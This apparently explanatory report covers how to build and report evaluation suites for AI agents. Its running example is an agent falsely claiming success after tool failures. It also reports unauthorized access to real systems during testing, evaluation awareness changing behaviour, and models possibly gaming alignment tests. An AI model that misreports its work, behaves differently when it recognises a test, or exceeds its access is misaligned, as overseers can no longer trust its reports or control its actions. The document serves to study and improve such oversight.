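- **Missing kinds of input**, when the riskiest kind of request is too rare to appear in the evaluation set. This makes the forecast too low.

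The last of these is the rare trigger from the start of this section. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A forecast based on ordinary prompts can't anticipate a separate group of much more dangerous ones. This may be why the Anthropic forecasts did better. One model wrote all the requests about each substance from the same kind of instruction, so they varied less than real prompts do.

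Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk scores do follow a line. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Without safeguards, the training also improved the password forecast, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The researchers also acknowledge that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

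*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number of samples needed for the second step of the Anthropic method. It estimates probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from about 500 samples by using *importance sampling*, which draws harmful answers more often and then corrects for the oversampling. The paper reports reliable forecasts for unseen requests, but its deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as its evaluation set, and all the requests were rewrites of the same 309 originals.

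Evaluators can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers that are far too long or endlessly repetitive. The researchers run a set of random prompts, keep the fraction with the most extreme answers, generate variations on those prompts, and repeat. If they keep a tenth at each of three stages, and a fifth of the last set crosses the threshold for a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They obtained estimates for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 tests.

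The method needs a mathematical description of the distribution of prompts, and nobody has one for real use. Eshra and colleagues therefore turn random numbers into strings of word fragments from another language model's vocabulary. The estimates varied substantially depending on which model they used for this. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates in deployment.

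## How would such a suite be built and reported, step by step?

False completion reports are common enough to count directly, without the methods for rare failures. Suppose a company's evaluators can run 5,000 tests of a new version of its agent. As in the earlier example, tools fail in 12% of real sessions. The agent falsely reports success in 30% of those sessions and 1% of the others, which is 4.48% of all sessions. The evaluators can see tool failures in their logs, but they don't know the rates of false reports.

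The team building the suite first writes down the population and period it should represent, for example every session in the first month after release in which a user gives the agent a task. Their sampling frame is sessions of the same kind from the four weeks before testing. The new agent redoes the tasks from the sampled sessions in a simulated environment, as in deployment simulation.

A complete frame is hard to get. When Anthropic looked for cybersecurity incidents like the one described earlier, it first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. The scan led to three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. But it left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth case. Anthropic noticed the gap only while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent group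 that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Dividing the 5,000 tests

| Part | Tests | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random core | 2,000 | Estimate the overall rate, whatever the causes |
| Extra tests for suspected causes | 1,500 | Measure the riskiest situations more precisely |
| Held-back random sample | 1,000 | Check the estimate before release |
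| Real sessions after release | 500 | Check whether the simulation matched real use |

The core gets the most tests because it is the only part that works even if the evaluators guessed every cause wrong. On its own, it would measure the true rate of 4.48% to within about 0.9 percentage points. Each test uses a different session and runs once.

For the extra tests, the evaluators might draw 600 sessions in which a tool failed, and 300 each from the longest sessions, those with vague instructions, and those whose results are hard for the user to check. Tool failures get the most tests because the evidence for them is strongest. Adding just those 600 narrows the margin of error from 0.9 points to about 0.55, while 600 more random sessions would narrow it only to 0.8. If tool failures turn out not to matter, the 600 tests are mostly wasted, but the estimate is no worse than one from the core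 tests alone.

The evaluators should draw these extra sessions at random from the logs instead of inventing them, so that they know each session's chance of selection. With a million sessions in the sampling frame, an ordinary session has a 0.2% chance of entering the core, so it stands for 500 sessions. A session with a tool failure has a further 0.5% chance of entering through the extra tests, so it stands for about 143. Sessions that belong to several of the suspected groups need even smaller weights.

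The evaluators also record features they don't use for drawing or weighting, such as the programming language, repeated commands, changes of instruction partway through, and whether the agent mentioned being tested. They should record them for every session, including those without a false report. Otherwise they can't tell whether a feature predicts failure or is just common.

### Checking and revising the estimate

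The evaluators fix their weights and grading rules before looking at any results. A separate team then tests the held-back sample, and people check each claim of completion against the files. If nothing is wrong, the two estimates should differ by less than about 1.4 points. This check would catch a two-point error about 80% of the time, but catching a one-point error that often would require a held-back sample of about 9,000 sessions.

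The core and the held-back sample are both random draws from the same frame, so a hidden cause would affect them equally. A large difference between their results therefore probably comes from a mistake in the weights, the grading or the records. For example, if people find 45 false reports in the held-back sample and the automatic grader flagged only 30 of them, the evaluators should correct the grader's figures. They can also search the failures for new causes and reweight by features they have already recorded.

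Adding the held-back sample to the main estimate after a revision can narrow the margin to about half a point. But the sample can then no longer serve as an independent check, so the 500 real sessions serve as the check after release. They would probably reveal a doubling of the rate, but not a much smaller error.

The evaluators would now report a rate of 4.5%, with an interval from 4.0% to 5.0%. That interval applies only to sessions they could sample. Suppose privacy rules excluded a quarter of all sessions:

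| Assumed rate in the excluded sessions | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| Half the measured rate | 3.9% |
| Same as the measured rate | 4.5% |
| Three times the measured rate | 6.7% |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 3.4% to 28.4% |

The range in the last row is based on no assumption about the excluded sessions and is too wide to be much use. A threshold is more informative. The overall rate would exceed 10% only if the agent misreported in more than about 27% of the excluded sessions. The simulation also adds error. OpenAI's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which alone would allow anything from 3.0% to 6.7%. Running thousands more simulated tests would do little to reduce the simulation error or the uncertainty about the excluded sessions.

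### Which steps have evidence behind them?

| Step | Support | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the population | The purpose of the test | The whole choice |
| Random core | Sampling theory and OpenAI's forecasts | Its size |
| Extra tests | Sampling theory, with mixed results from experiments on unequal allocation | Which causes to suspect |
| Unused features | The New Hampshire poll of 2016, which its authors could correct afterwards | Which features to record |
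| Weighting | Mathematics, if the chances of selection are known | How to adjust for lost or unusable sessions |
| Held-back sample | The academic surveys that exposed the 2015 UK polling error | How large a difference should prompt a revision |
| Revising | Weak: American polls were no more accurate in 2020, after most had added education | When to stop |
| Sensitivity bound | Algebra and one reanalysis of vaccine surveys | Which assumptions are plausible |

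How to split the budget is also a judgment call. A company that already trusted its grader and records could shift half of the held-back sample's budget to real sessions after release, where the larger errors are likely to be.

### A version without usage data

An outside evaluator can't draw the random core, so they must first choose a substitute population. One candidate is the bug reports that maintainers of popular open-source projects closed in the last three months. Anyone can sample these at random, and each one gives the agent a definite task to finish. This population includes no private code and few beginners, and the evaluator should disclose both gaps.

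The evaluator could draw 2,000 tests from this list and design 1,500 more around suspected causes, for example by making tools fail on purpose. Another 1,000 could come from an unrelated source, such as sessions donated by volunteers. If the agent misreports at different rates on apparently similar tasks from the two sources, some unrecorded feature affects misreporting. Similar rates are weaker evidence that no such feature exists, because both sources may omit the same situations. The evaluator can use the last 500 tests on the kinds of tasks where the rates differ most.

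Without usage data, no set of weights is correct, so the evaluator should show several. Suppose agent A misreports 1% of short tasks, 3% of long tasks, and 30% of tasks where a tool fails, while agent B's rates are 0.5%, 2%, and 12%.

| Weighting | Short / long / tool fails | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools rarely fail | 60% / 38% / 2% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Public bug reports | 80% / 10% / 10% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
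| Donated sessions | 60% / 20% / 20% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Equal weights | 33% / 33% / 33% | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Agent A's rate could be 2% or 11%, so the evaluator should not publish a single figure for real use. The comparison is much more stable, since B does better in all three groups and A misreports roughly twice as often as B under every weighting. The evaluator could defensibly claim that B made fewer false reports than A on tasks from these sources. However, a hidden cause within the groups could still make A the more honest agent in real use.

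### When developers know the tests

After a suite is published, developers can train on it. The agent then behaves better on the tested tasks because they are in the suite, even if they originally resembled the untested tasks perfectly. The tested tasks in each cell no longer represent the untested ones in that cell, and weighting can't correct this.

Some tests have public solutions from the start. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledges that this is true of about 34% of the tasks in its HCAST suite, whose solutions are almost certainly in the training data of leading models.

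Keeping the solutions secret solves only part of the problem. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, point out that a developer who knows the *kinds* of task in a suite can specialize in them without seeing any test items. They model evaluation as a game in which the evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains a model to get the best score, and the evaluator then runs the test. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks and doesn't know every task that matters, the developer has no reason to improve on tasks outside the set. They prove that no such fixed set can guarantee the best outcome for society.

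If the evaluator instead picks a task at random from a secret set, the developer does best by improving on everything it thinks might come up, which may include tasks the evaluator doesn't have. So an evaluator who knows less than the developer can get broader coverage by keeping the set secret.

The guarantee that comes with this result is loose, though. Let $\mu$ be the mix of tasks that matters to society, $\tilde\pi_E$ the mix the developer expects, and $B$ the largest possible difference between two models on any task. The loss compared with the best possible model is at most

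$$4B \times \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi_E)$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The loss can't exceed $B$ in any case, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.25. Secrecy also does nothing about tasks that neither side has thought of.

If the evaluator reveals $k$ tasks in each round of testing, the developer gradually learns even a secret mix of tasks and specializes in it. A small $k$ slows this down but makes the score noisier, because the score's variance is roughly proportional to $1/k$. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The tasks drew on eight skills, four of which the evaluator knew at the start. The harm from specialization kept growing when the evaluator never changed the mix, but rose and then declined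 when the evaluator kept adding skills it had missed.

Evaluators can find out what they have missed by collecting users' reports of failures, auditing coverage, and checking whether models' rankings change with the choice of tests. The worst policy in the simulation was to reveal many tasks and update slowly, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default.

If the random core of the company's own suite comes from recent use, training toward that mix of sessions also trains toward what users actually do. The company only has to keep the test sessions out of training and draw new ones for each version. Outside evaluators need more secrecy because their mix may not match actual use. Replacing old items with new ones of the same kinds prevents memorization but still lets developers specialize in those kinds, so evaluators also have to change the kinds of task.

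Keeping the tests secret also requires controlling where they run, because a company that hosts its own model can often read every prompt an evaluator sends. The US government's AI Technology Evaluation program, which NIST (2026) describes in a July road map, addresses this by testing volunteered models on unseen data in an isolated environment.

Evaluators can check whether an agent was trained on known tests by publishing a random subset and comparing the agent's misreporting rates on the published and secret tests. Suppose they publish 500 of 3,000 comparable tests, and the next agent misreports 4.5% of the secret ones. They would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the agent's rate on the published tests were 2%, but only about a 15% chance if it were 3.5%.

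Refreshing a suite makes results harder to compare over time. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time. Some older models were tested on only 713 or 880 of the 1,055 problems used for newer models. A change in the score may therefore reflect the new tests, unless the evaluators also run the old model on them.

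### What to disclose

Evaluators have no settled standard to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The 2015 polling inquiry's recommendation to register quotas and weights in advance would be a good start. For the company's 5,000-test suite, a report might contain:

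| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Sessions with a task to finish, in the first month after release; private sessions (25%) excluded |
| Source of items | Random draws from four weeks of logs, replayed with simulated tools |
| Strata | 600 extra tests with tool failures and 300 for each of three other suspected causes |
| Weights | One divided by each session's chance of selection |
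| Changes since the last version | New random core; vague instructions added as a suspected cause |
| Causes considered but not measured | The user's experience; the effect of recognizing a test |

The last row is easy to leave half finished. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavior tests scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score that high means researchers' readings of the model's internal state linked its recognition of a test to something it chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the card for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't use the 43% to correct the measured rate of any behavior.

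All this disclosure can make a suite easier to train against. In the Stanford model, a developer gains by learning the mix of tasks, so publishing the strata helps developers even if every test item stays secret. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the strata only after the tests and changing the suspected causes in the next version.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping tests private can make them harder to audit and can weaken public accountability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra also notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game companies' alignment tests. A reasonable compromise is to publish the design and show the secret items to independent reviewers, who can then say whether the methods would work.

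### Would the methods have detected a higher risk?

Reviewers should ask whether a suite would have given a worse result if the agent had been worse. The earlier suite with too few tool failures does badly by this standard. If the agent misreported after 60% of tool failures instead of 30%, the true rate would rise from 4.5% to 8.1%, but the suite's weighted estimate would rise only from 1.35% to 1.7%. A random core would show the whole increase, apart from sampling error.

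METR addressed this question in October 2026 for a much broader danger than false reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that severe and pervasive misalignment in its models was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of the company's alignment tests. The report listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

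Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly lightweight review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included more than the public version. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

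METR had much more access for two documents it published in November, on AI's role in speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
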